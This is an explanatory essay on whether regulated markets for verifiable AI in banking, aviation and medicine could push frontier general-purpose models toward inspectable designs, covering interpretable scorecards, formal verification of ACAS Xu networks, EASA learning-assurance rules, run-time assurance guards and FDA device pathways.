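# Whether regulated markets for verifiable AI can shape the architecture of frontier general-purpose models

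## What would it mean for a regulated market to shape frontier AI?

Aviation, medicine and finance demand more evidence about a computer system than most markets do. A regulated niche is a market where nobody may sell or use a product until it meets a regulator's evidence requirements. These niches interest people who worry that nobody can see inside the most capable AI systems, because a hospital or a bank might pay for a system that somebody can check. Some hope this demand will sustain checkable designs, or even bring them into widely used general-purpose models. Others expect buyers in these niches to choose small, specialized systems, leaving the general market unchanged.

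Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Those behind today's chatbots are end-to-end models, meaning that a developer trains a single network from input to output without writing down its goal separately or designing its internal parts by hand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". An inspectable design is an architecture built so that people can read, and ideally edit, what it computes or what objective it pursues. It may contain an explicit objective, which is a goal or cost function present as a readable input or component, not only implied by the trained weights.

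### One bank, two products

Suppose two vendors want to sell a bank a tool for deciding which loan applicants to accept. One sells a scorecard. A missed payment in the past two years adds two points, debts above half of yearly income add one, ten years at the same address subtract one, and a printed table converts the total into a probability of default. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls this type of model a scoring system: a few factors, each worth a whole number of points. The other vendor sells access to a general chatbot, which can read the applicant's letters, summarise the accounts and, if a loan officer asks, give an opinion on the loan. Neither the bank nor the vendor can list the steps that lead to that opinion.

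The scorecard need not come from an expert's hunch. Rudin describes how a machine-learning algorithm can find one, by searching a family *F* of simple models for the model *f* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies applicant } i] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

The sum is the share of *n* past applicants whom the model got wrong, size(*f*) is the number of terms in the model, and λ is the penalty for each term. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a line to the card only if the line cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

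That is a small example of the performance penalty, the capability, speed or cost advantage that a developer gives up by choosing an inspectable design. Rudin thinks the penalty is often close to nothing when the data come as tables with meaningful columns. On a project to predict electrical failures across New York City, she reports, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results and repair the data mattered more. Loan applications are much like this, but a result about tables is weak evidence about chatbots, which have to converse on any subject.

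### Inspectable, verified, validated

People often run three properties together when they talk about AI that a regulator could trust.

A model is inspectable if people can read it. A model can fail this test because it is too complicated to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is secret, but Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read it if the company published it. The bank could face the same obstacle with its scorecard. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), three US bank regulators note that vendors might not hand over the underlying code, data or methodology.

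A system is formally verified when someone has proved mathematically that it satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. Suppose the bank also considers a small neural network that turns ten numbers into one risk score and whose weights nobody can interpret. The bank wants to know that a higher income, all else equal, never raises an applicant's risk score. A verification program can work through the network layer by layer and compute bounds on how much the score can change as income rises, across the whole range of permitted applicants. If even the worst case shows no increase, the property holds for every applicant in the range, including those nobody tested. If the worst case does show an increase, the bounds may be too loose, so the result is inconclusive. A successful proof doesn't make the weights easier to interpret, and it establishes nothing about other properties,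 such as whether the network can identify applicants who will default. The chatbot can't be verified to give sound advice on loans in this way, because nobody has a formula for sound advice.

Validated means that the model performed well in tests. The Federal Reserve describes validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, which includes comparing its outputs with what later happened. For the scorecard, the bank would compare old scores with which borrowers defaulted. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes an engineering author's point that high accuracy on the available data does not prove good performance on every possible combination of inputs. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that its makers found was relying on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine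 and had nothing to do with the patient. Such a network can score well in tests but become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment.

A readable model can also be wrong. The Burgess score, a 1928 model that predicted who would violate parole, added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Because anyone could read the score, this fault is easy to find.

Explanation software does not make a chatbot inspectable. Many vendors add a second, simpler model that approximates the opaque one and use it to explain the opaque model's outputs. Rudin objects that an approximation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that even a close match may rely on different factors than the original does.

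### Four depths of influence

A regulated market can influence a frontier developer at four depths. In the bank's case they look like this:

1. The frontier model's architecture or training changes. Because banks insist on it, the chatbot's developer rebuilds the general model so that people can read it, and a student who uses the chatbot for homework gets the rebuilt model too.
2. The developer keeps a second, inspectable product line. The bank buys a readable scorer, and the chatbot stays as it was.
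3. Only the wrapper changes. A wrapper is the checks, monitors, documents or human review that people place around a model without changing its architecture. The bank uses the ordinary chatbot, with a filter on its answers, a log of every exchange and a loan officer who signs each decision.
4. Only documents and test evidence change. The developer hands the bank a thicker file of test results about the same product, which runs exactly as before.

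Depth 1, the strong claim, requires spillover, which means that requirements from one sector or buyer change products for the general market. Depth 2 is the two-tier market, in which regulated niches use inspectable designs and the general market uses end-to-end models. A specialist firm may well supply the readable scorer instead of the frontier developer, but the result for the chatbot is the same. Developers can also get around all four through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving a company, an activity or a product launch to a jurisdiction with weaker rules.

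American bank supervision currently exerts little pressure towards depth 1. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators define "model" to include statistical scorecards, but their guidance excludes generative AI, and therefore chatbots. They set no enforceable standard even for scorecards. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of these regulators, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, so the scope of the guidance may change.

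### The argument for two tiers

In *Black Boxes for Low Stakes, Interpretable AI for High Stakes*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 May 2026, Logan Riggs Smith argues for a two-tier market. Smith works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) had already proposed the division, tracing the field's methods to low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, and urging interpretable models for anything high-stakes. Smith adds an economic argument about how the division might come about.

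He claims that if developers could build models that were ten times less efficient but completely interpretable, the result would be a multi-billion-dollar industry. By "interpretable" he means that people can cleanly debug problems in the model and make strong claims about its robustness. This requires much more than readability, and the robustness requirement is close to a requirement for verification.

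Smith argues that developers of narrow models could afford a tenfold training cost because those models are small. Networks for medical imaging have roughly 10 to 150 million parameters, far fewer than a general language model. He also estimates that his preferred architecture, the tensor network, would cost much less than tenfold. His argument seems right about computing costs but leaves out staff. Rudin points out that a readable model also requires domain experts, who must decide what "readable" means for the task, and analysts whom many organisations do not employ.

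The next claim is that buyers would pay. Smith's example is a biological model that a company trains for ten times as long so that researchers can extract the human markers of dementia from it. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that researchers have already found a new class of biomarkers by examining a model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease. Amodei writes that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes financial uses and is a legal obstacle in mortgage assessment, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. He also says that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that especially value explanations.

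The record of COMPAS is evidence against this. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin found it about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, as a three-line rule list that considers only age, sex and prior offences. The rule list is free, yet courts kept buying the proprietary tool. Rudin sees no obvious business model for the transparent one, because a vendor can hardly charge per prediction for three lines that anyone can copy. This objection is strongest for the smallest models. A readable network with 100 million parameters would be much harder to copy from a court exhibit, and its owner could license it. But the claim that buyers would pay is still a forecast, and governments may have to take the buyers' place, as Britain's research funder ARIA has tried to do for mathematically checked AI.

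In the last step, Smith argues, regulators can require the better option once it works. Industry may adopt a voluntary standard that legislators later make compulsory, or legislators may pass a rule quickly after a disaster because the remedy already exists. He also imagines the first company with a working product lobbying for stricter interpretability rules, which he half-jokingly calls a good kind of regulatory capture. Rudin had earlier suggested a similar rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder version would only require sellers of black boxes to report the accuracy of the interpretable alternatives.

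Either version would ban an opaque credit scorer. The stronger one would not ban the general chatbot, because it bans opaque models only where a readable model performs as well, and none matches the chatbot.

Smith does not claim otherwise. He envisions general black-box models for low-stakes work, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and narrow, robust models in banks, power grids and medicine. He imagines the large laboratories training a big opaque model first and then distilling single tasks from it into interpretable models, which would leave the big model unchanged. In *If You're Interpreting Less Than 1B Parameter Models* he writes that getting frontier models to become tensor networks is not "the main value add". In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* he states a larger hope, that profits from reliable narrow systems would draw investment away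 from unreliable general ones. That would change how much money frontier models attract, which could matter a great deal, but it is a different claim from depth 1.

The whole argument also depends on a technology that does not exist. Smith says interpretability is unsolved and gives his own line of research a 40% chance of solving it. He cannot yet interpret even a tensor network the size of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

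### Mammograms and medicine bottles

Smith cites two precedents from American health regulation to argue that a better option can become a legal requirement. Both happened much as he describes, but what they changed is a separate question.

In 1987 the American College of Radiology began a voluntary accreditation programme for mammography, and in 1992 Congress made accreditation compulsory. Smith says that only half of facilities applied and only half of those passed. *MQSA historic success becomes regulatory threat*, in Diagnostic Imaging, gives somewhat higher figures: by 1992 about 7,200 of an estimated 11,000 facilities had applied, and just over 4,600 had accreditation. Even on these figures, more than half of all facilities lacked it. According to *Mammography Services*, a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, the new national standards were substantially the College's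 own, and many facilities had to improve their practices to qualify. This is strong evidence that a voluntary standard can become law and then make providers improve.

The duties, however, mostly concern evidence and procedure. The National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) lists quality-control tests, an annual survey by a physicist, record-keeping for at least five years and a yearly audit of medical outcomes. Most of these are depth 3 or depth 4 in the bank's terms. The rules also did not spread to neighbouring markets on their own. In the Diagnostic Imaging article, the breast-imaging specialist Etta Pisano was still predicting that similar regulation would one day reach the rest of radiology.

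The second precedent was faster and broader. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide, and on 5 November the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a rule requiring tamper-resistant packaging (FDA, 1998). Although the poisonings involved one brand, the rule covered almost all over-the-counter medicines, with exceptions such as insulin and throat lozenges. *CPG Sec. 450.500* (1992), an FDA compliance guide, shows that it also covered some cosmetic mouth-care products. Manufacturers had known how to make tamper-resistant packages since the early 1900s, which fits Smith's condition that the remedy must already be available.

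So spillover from a single case can be quick and broad. In this case, though, it changed the packaging and not the drug. Better packaging was the right response, because investigators found that somebody had put the cyanide into the capsules after they reached the shops (FDA, 1994). A disaster that began inside an AI model might push a regulator to regulate the model itself. The regulator could then demand a different architecture only if somebody had one to sell.

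### Why the niches might stay niches

The opposing view accepts most of what Smith says about banks and hospitals but denies that any of it would affect general-purpose models. One reason is that customers of a general chatbot compare capability and price, so a developer who accepts worse performance to serve banks would lose other customers. Smith himself doubts that anyone would deploy tensor networks as a frontier model if they scaled much worse, for example 50% worse.

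The remaining question is what regulated buyers need. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, says that AI models need not be interpretable to be useful. If regulators agree, good test results and a human signature will be enough, and the bank's demand will stop at depth 3 or 4. The kind of interpretability that Amodei wants would, if achieved, make this outcome more likely. He describes a "brain scan" for ordinary end-to-end models, and a bank that could rely on such a scan would have no reason to ask for a different architecture. Developers who used the scans to correct their training would be changing something at depth 1, but regulated customers might have had little to do with it. When he wrote, Amodei also thought it was too early for a law to require such scans, because nobody could yet say what the law should ask for.

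The strong claim would gain support if a developer released to the general public a flagship model with a readable architecture or a changed training process, and if contracts, a regulator's requirements or the developer's own account linked the change to regulated customers. Evidence of that link is essential because a developer might adopt a readable design simply to make its own debugging easier. The case for a two-tier market would be stronger if readable models beat opaque rivals for contracts in banks and hospitals while the flagships remained end-to-end. It would count against both the strong claim and the two-tier market if banks began to decide loans with an ordinary chatbot, a log and an officer's signature, and their supervisors accepted this.

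## What must an AI system prove before it is used in aircraft?

Aviation has the most demanding software approval process of the three sectors, so its regulators seem the most likely to insist on readable designs. The established process comes close to requiring them where a software failure could destroy an aircraft, because engineers must justify the code line by line. For less critical functions, European regulators are drafting rules that would let a developer use an unreadable neural network in aircraft, provided the developer shows how it behaves within a declared set of operating conditions.

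### Approving ordinary code

Engineers first assign a function's software a level based on what would happen if the function failed. The usual route to approval is DO-178C, a standard from the US industry body RTCA that both US and European authorities accept. The probabilities below come from the airworthiness rules for large aircraft.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated probability per flight hour | What tests of the code must cover |
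|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | Every branch of every decision |
| C | Major: much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slight inconvenience or extra work | 10⁻³ | No set coverage of the code |
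| E | No effect on safety | No limit | Nothing |

These probabilities apply to whole systems. DO-178C attaches no failure rate to software, because nobody could measure a rate that small. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives the rule that *n* independent trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying. Authorities rely instead on evidence of how engineers wrote and checked the code, and they demand more of it at the higher levels.

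Much of that evidence consists of tracing. Suppose the cockpit must sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers divide this requirement into smaller ones, such as how often to read the altimeter and which switch reports the position of the gear. A programmer then writes the code, and the engineers record which requirement each line serves and which test checks it. If a line serves no requirement, they must remove or explain it, since it might do something nobody asked for.

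At level A, testers must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three cases are enough here: low with the gear up (warning), low with the gear down (no warning) and high with the gear up (no warning). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that engineers also examine invalid inputs, degraded sensor data and failed equipment.

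### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Now suppose the function is to find a runway in a camera image. Engineers can still write the top requirement, for example that the system must locate the runway's corners to within a few pixels from five kilometres away. They cannot write the more detailed requirements below it, because nobody knows how to define a runway in terms of pixels. Instead, training sets perhaps a few million weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to the requirement it serves.

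The industry's own standards committee locates the problem at the same step. SAE International and EUROCAE are the American and European bodies behind many aviation standards. Their slides for a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast software that people design for other people to audit with a low-level design that a machine develops and that nobody can trace directly to functional needs.

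Engineers can trace all of the program that multiplies the weights by the pixels, since it is ordinary code. But coverage tests are nearly worthless, because the same multiplications run for every image. One photograph exercises almost every statement in the program, even if the network has learned nothing about runways.

### Proving something about ACAS Xu

Mathematical proof is another way to justify a network, and its best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. At each moment, the system chooses one of five instructions: "clear of conflict", which means no manoeuvre is necessary, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers originally computed the answers in advance and stored them in a table of about two gigabytes, which is a lot for a certified flight computer. Researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the table in less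 than three megabytes. This saved memory but replaced a table that engineers could look up entry by entry with networks they could not read.

Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) examined these networks in *Reluplex*, named after the solver they built. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous instruction and the time left before the two aircraft reach the same height. Each takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs. It has six layers of 50 units, with about 13,000 weights, and outputs a score for each instruction. The instruction with the lowest score is chosen.

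One property is easy to put into words. If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network should give "clear of conflict" a low score. In symbols,

$$\rho \ge 55{,}947.691 \;\wedge\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145 \;\wedge\; v_{\text{int}} \le 60 \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{clear}} \le 1500$$

ρ is the distance in feet (about 17 kilometres), the two speeds are in feet per second, and *y* is the score. The property does not restrict the two angles, so it covers an intruder coming from any direction.

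The solver proves this by searching for a counterexample, a set of numbers that satisfies the network's equations and the three conditions on the left but gives a score above 1500. If none exists, the property holds for every encounter it describes.

The hard part is that each unit outputs max(0, *z*), which is zero when its input *z* is negative and *z* otherwise. A toy network shows why this matters. Take an input *x* between 0 and 1 and two units:

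$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 1-2x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The claim is that *y* never exceeds 1. Calculating bounds layer by layer, as in the bank's small risk network, gives at most 1 for each unit and so at most 2 for *y*, which is too loose to prove the claim. The solver can instead split the problem into cases. If the first unit is on, *x* is above one half, the second unit is off, and *y* = 2*x* − 1, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, *y* = 1 − 2*x*, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the claim is proved.

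An ACAS Xu network has 300 units that follow the rule max(0, *z*), which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, too many to try. Reluplex begins with a standard algorithm for linear equations and lets some units temporarily break the rule. It repairs them one at a time and splits into cases only when the repairs keep failing, so it doesn't have to check most of the patterns.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) credits Reluplex with proving ten properties of the early networks, but the original results were more mixed. For the property above, the solver finished on 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also found counterexamples to some of the other properties, which are useful because they identify an exact encounter in which the network goes wrong. Even proving every property would not show that two aircraft never collide, because these properties concern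 the scores at a single moment and not the flight that follows.

Verification has scaled a good deal since 2017. Tools such as α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, compute bounds quickly on graphics processors and split cases only where the bounds are too loose. They can handle image classifiers with millions of weights. But the properties they prove tend to be narrower, typically that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular photograph will change its label. The ACAS Xu property covers a whole region of encounters, and Katz and colleagues could state it because the inputs were five meaningful quantities and the table already recorded good answers. A frontier model has neither advantage, and it has many thousands of times more weights than the classifiers.

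### What EASA wants instead of tracing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded to the broken chain by moving much of the evidence from the code to the data. In the traditional V-shaped process, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. In a joint project in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing neural networks for aircraft, adapted this into a W-shaped process for machine learning, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). EASA changed its process to accommodate the network rather than asking for a different kind of model.

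EASA calls the result learning assurance and set it out in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper of March 2024. For the runway detector, the steps would look roughly like this:

1. The developer writes the requirements and declares the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network should work. These might include daylight, visibility above five kilometres, paved runways and approach angles between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees.
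2. The developer collects and labels images, separates those for training from those for testing, and shows that they represent the whole domain.
3. The developer chooses a type of model, a training method and measures of success, and records the reasons.
4. Engineers train and tune the network.
5. They test it on images that it has never seen, estimate how far its performance could fall on new ones, and check that small disturbances do not upset it.
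6. They convert the network for the aircraft's computer, which may involve rounding its weights.
7. They test the converted version again, since rounding can change its answers.
8. People independent of the developers check the data and the training, and engineers test the complete system against the original requirements.

Step 3 leaves the choice of architecture to the developer. Most of the work is in steps 2 and 5, and it can be heavy. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA wants quantified limits on error and evidence about rare cases, in addition to good test scores. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach EASA suggests: dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Five conditions with ten intervals each produce 100,000 boxes. Twenty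 conditions produce 10²⁰, too many for any developer to put even one image in each.

This arithmetic favours narrow systems more than readable ones. A runway detector with a short list of conditions might pass, but a general chatbot has no such list because its users can type anything.

EASA does want explanations. Its paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) lists transparency among its main themes and says the level of detail should suit the safety and operational context. The requirement covers what users and authorities need to know about a system's purpose, limits and outputs, so engineers could meet much of it without knowing what any individual weight does. Explanations also do not always improve decisions. Tan cites Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations,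 whether or not these were correct.

### The state of the rules in October 2026

None of EASA's AI-specific requirements are in force yet. On 10 November 2025 the agency published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that cooperate with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA expects to add generative models, including language models, later, among other techniques. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them by September. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework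 to particular areas of aviation.

EASA's concept papers cover more because they are not law. The 2024 paper classed language models as hybrid AI and left them for later editions. In June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent. The announcement does not mention language models.

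mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog summary, reports that the new edition of EASA's guidance includes language models and cautiously allows off-the-shelf ones, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. It also says that EASA confines the guidance to systems with specific jobs, since artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". According to the summary, EASA also proposes to lower a system's required assurance by one level if the system makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If this account is right, developers could offer a proven safety benefit in place of some assurance, which is unlikely to push them towards less capable but more readable designs.

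The industry standard that should supply the detail, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments on a draft and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In October 2026, Tan still describes it as a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only models that are trained by supervised learning and stop learning before they enter service. It will not cover today's chatbots, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report on that technique for June 2027.

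The FAA's written guidance goes less far. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles, not certification requirements. The agency wants to begin with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the American and European approaches as complementary but different, so a manufacturer who sells in both markets has to satisfy both.

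Regulators have probably not yet certified a safety-related machine-learning function for flight. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first applications to be runway-overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought an AI traffic detector might win approval early in 2026, but no public report confirms that it did. CAPA's *Embraer receives EASA certification for ROAAS technology on E-Jet E2 aircraft* reports that EASA has certified a runway-overrun warning for Embraer's E2 jets, but does not say that it uses machine learning. It may not, since conventional code can estimate stopping distance from speed, position and runway length.

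### Readable code at the top, evidence below

For machine learning, these rules require evidence about behaviour within a declared domain, not an inspectable architecture. A developer can supply that evidence for an opaque network. ACAS Xu shows that even formal verification, the strongest form of evidence, doesn't require anyone to understand what the weights mean.

At levels A and B, though, the rules have nearly the same effect as a ban on opaque designs. The draft ED-324 can't be used above level C, which leaves DO-178C, and a trained network can't meet that standard's tracing requirements in the usual way. An applicant could still negotiate special conditions with an authority but would have no agreed method to follow. Designers of flight-control functions will therefore normally write readable code, as they do now. The rules protect this existing niche, where nobody needs a readable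 version of a chatbot.

There is also some demand for readable AI. EASA notes in its 2024 paper that high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based systems, which reason from explicit facts and rules. Kairós Aeroespacial says its cockpit assistant will let the crew trace its reasoning, according to AVweb. Both cases suggest that strict evidence requirements can sustain inspectable designs within a regulated niche, but they give a frontier developer no reason to change its main product.

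### A guard around the network

Engineers can also use an opaque network in a critical function if the rest of the system stops it from causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), cited by Tan, argue that if engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, the system around it should compensate. One option is a strongly assured guard that checks the component's outputs while it runs. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM has published a practice for it, F3269, which it first wrote for drones.

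Suppose a neural network steers a drone near the ground. Each time the network proposes a manoeuvre, a simple monitor calculates where it would take the aircraft. If a basic climb could still avoid the terrain from there, the monitor allows the manoeuvre. Otherwise a conventional autopilot takes over and climbs. The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible, so it sometimes overrules manoeuvres that would have turned out fine. Engineers can then apply the strictest requirements to the monitor and the autopilot, which are small and readable.

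If the network proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and the guard misses one such proposal in 100,000, the combination fails about once in a billion hours, provided the two kinds of failure are independent. They would not be independent if the network and the guard relied on the same camera, for example, because fog could make both fail at once.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposed keeping part of the original ACAS Xu table on board as a safety net for the network. This saves less memory than using the network alone but provides more assurance.

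Run-time assurance is a wrapper (depth 3 in the earlier list), so the developer doesn't have to change the network. It works best where engineers can calculate what counts as safe, such as a minimum height above the ground. A chatbot's advice to a pilot, like its advice on a loan, has no such measure. Asking a second language model to judge the first is a weak substitute, because both may make the same mistakes. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, including larger models from different companies.

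### General models in the engineering office

Frontier models are more likely to enter aviation as office tools than as cockpit systems. Engineers produce a lot of code, drawings, analysis and paperwork before an aircraft flies, and a general model can help with all of it. Whether a regulator examines that model depends on how its output is checked and used. In its September 2026 paper, EASA states that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". It says that people who rely on a tool's output without such verification in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

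Qualification means giving evidence about the tool itself. For airborne software, engineers follow a companion standard, DO-330, and the effort depends on what errors the tool could cause and how critical the software is. A chatbot's developer would struggle to provide this evidence, especially if it updates the model every few months. Engineers can avoid the problem by verifying the tool's output instead. A general model could write the code for the landing-gear warning, and engineers could then trace, review and test the code as if a colleague had written it. The regulator would examine only the code, which is readable even though the model is not.

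Tan tried something like this with the structural analysis of a section of wing spar, divided into 17 units of work. A generative model wrote the program that defines the part's shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Established software calculated the stresses. Tan had decided in advance what evidence would show that the results no longer depended on the fineness of the simulation's grid. Where that evidence fell short, the question went to engineering judgement, even where the stresses looked acceptable. This was a single study of one part, led by Tan, who claims neither certification nor a gain in productivity. But it shows that people can set strict rules for accepting AI-generated work without knowing how the model produced it.

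The word "fully" limits how far this can go. A computer can check the geometry of a part in seconds, so a general model can save real effort there. Paperwork is harder to check. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) proposes using language models to help engineers manage the many regulatory documents behind a new engine. If a model lists the rules that apply, an engineer can quickly confirm that each one exists, but must search the documents again to be sure that none is missing. Tired reviewers may skip that search. Tan also warns that a person's recorded approval does not make a result correct, and that training alone does not stop people from trusting automation too much.

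EASA may still tighten its approach, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate area of work for 2024 to 2027. Bug's *Airbus integrira napredne AI modele Mistrala u sve segmente poslovanja*, a Croatian news report, says that Airbus has already licensed the full range of products from the French developer Mistral AI, partly to support engineers during development, testing and certification. The agreement also gives Airbus access to Mistral's researchers and a chance to influence its future products, which Airbus could use to ask for a readable architecture. The requirements that Bug reports, however, are about security and control, including the option to run the models on Airbus's own networks.

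## Do medical regulators require models that can be inspected?

Medical regulators mostly do not require models that can be inspected. The US regulator, FDA, has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, and a manufacturer can take any of its routes to market with a model whose workings nobody can interpret. US device law rewards reviewable reasoning only in an exemption for software that advises clinicians, where FDA considers whether a doctor can check the advice, not whether an engineer can interpret the model.

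### How an AI device reaches the market

The process starts with intended use, the medical purpose that the manufacturer claims. Suppose a company has trained a neural network to spot collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It could claim that the software helps radiologists decide which X-rays to read first. Claiming that the software diagnoses collapsed lungs without a radiologist would require much stronger evidence, even though the network would be identical.

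The FDA lists three routes to market. The most common is 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The X-ray company would pick an older product with the same purpose and compare results. If its network flags 188 of 200 test X-rays that show a collapsed lung and leaves unflagged 752 of 800 that do not, it scores 94% on both counts. If the older product scored 93%, the company has a good case. It must also show that the test X-rays represent the patients and X-ray machines the software will be used with, but it does not have to explain how the network recognises a collapsed lung.

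A company can make a De Novo request for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device, and later products can then use that device for comparison. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials.

Under the 510(k) comparison, once one opaque network is on the market, the next only has to match it. A competitor's readable model gets no credit for being readable unless that improves its results.

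Manufacturers also want to retrain their models, and a significant change would normally require a new application. Since the end of 2022, US law has let FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and how it will control the risks. The X-ray company might plan to retrain every year on images from new machines, test the result on X-rays it has never used, and release the update only if both scores stay above 93%. It could then update the network without a new application, provided the intended use stays the same. Such plans suit opaque models well because they govern data and test results.

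### More than 1,600 devices, mostly for images

FDA's list of AI devices reached 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) puts the total a year earlier at 1,451. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common use was measuring things in images, although its share had recently fallen. These products are narrow, and are more like the runway detector than a chatbot.

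Authorised AI devices often have little evidence behind them. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that of 1,357 authorised devices, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. A device can pass the 510(k) comparison without anyone knowing whether it helps patients.

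### An exemption for advice that a doctor can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of FDA's hands. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
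3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The restriction on images keeps most radiology software under FDA regulation, even when its logic is easy to follow. A program that measures a tumour on a scan and then applies a three-line rule still counts as a medical device.

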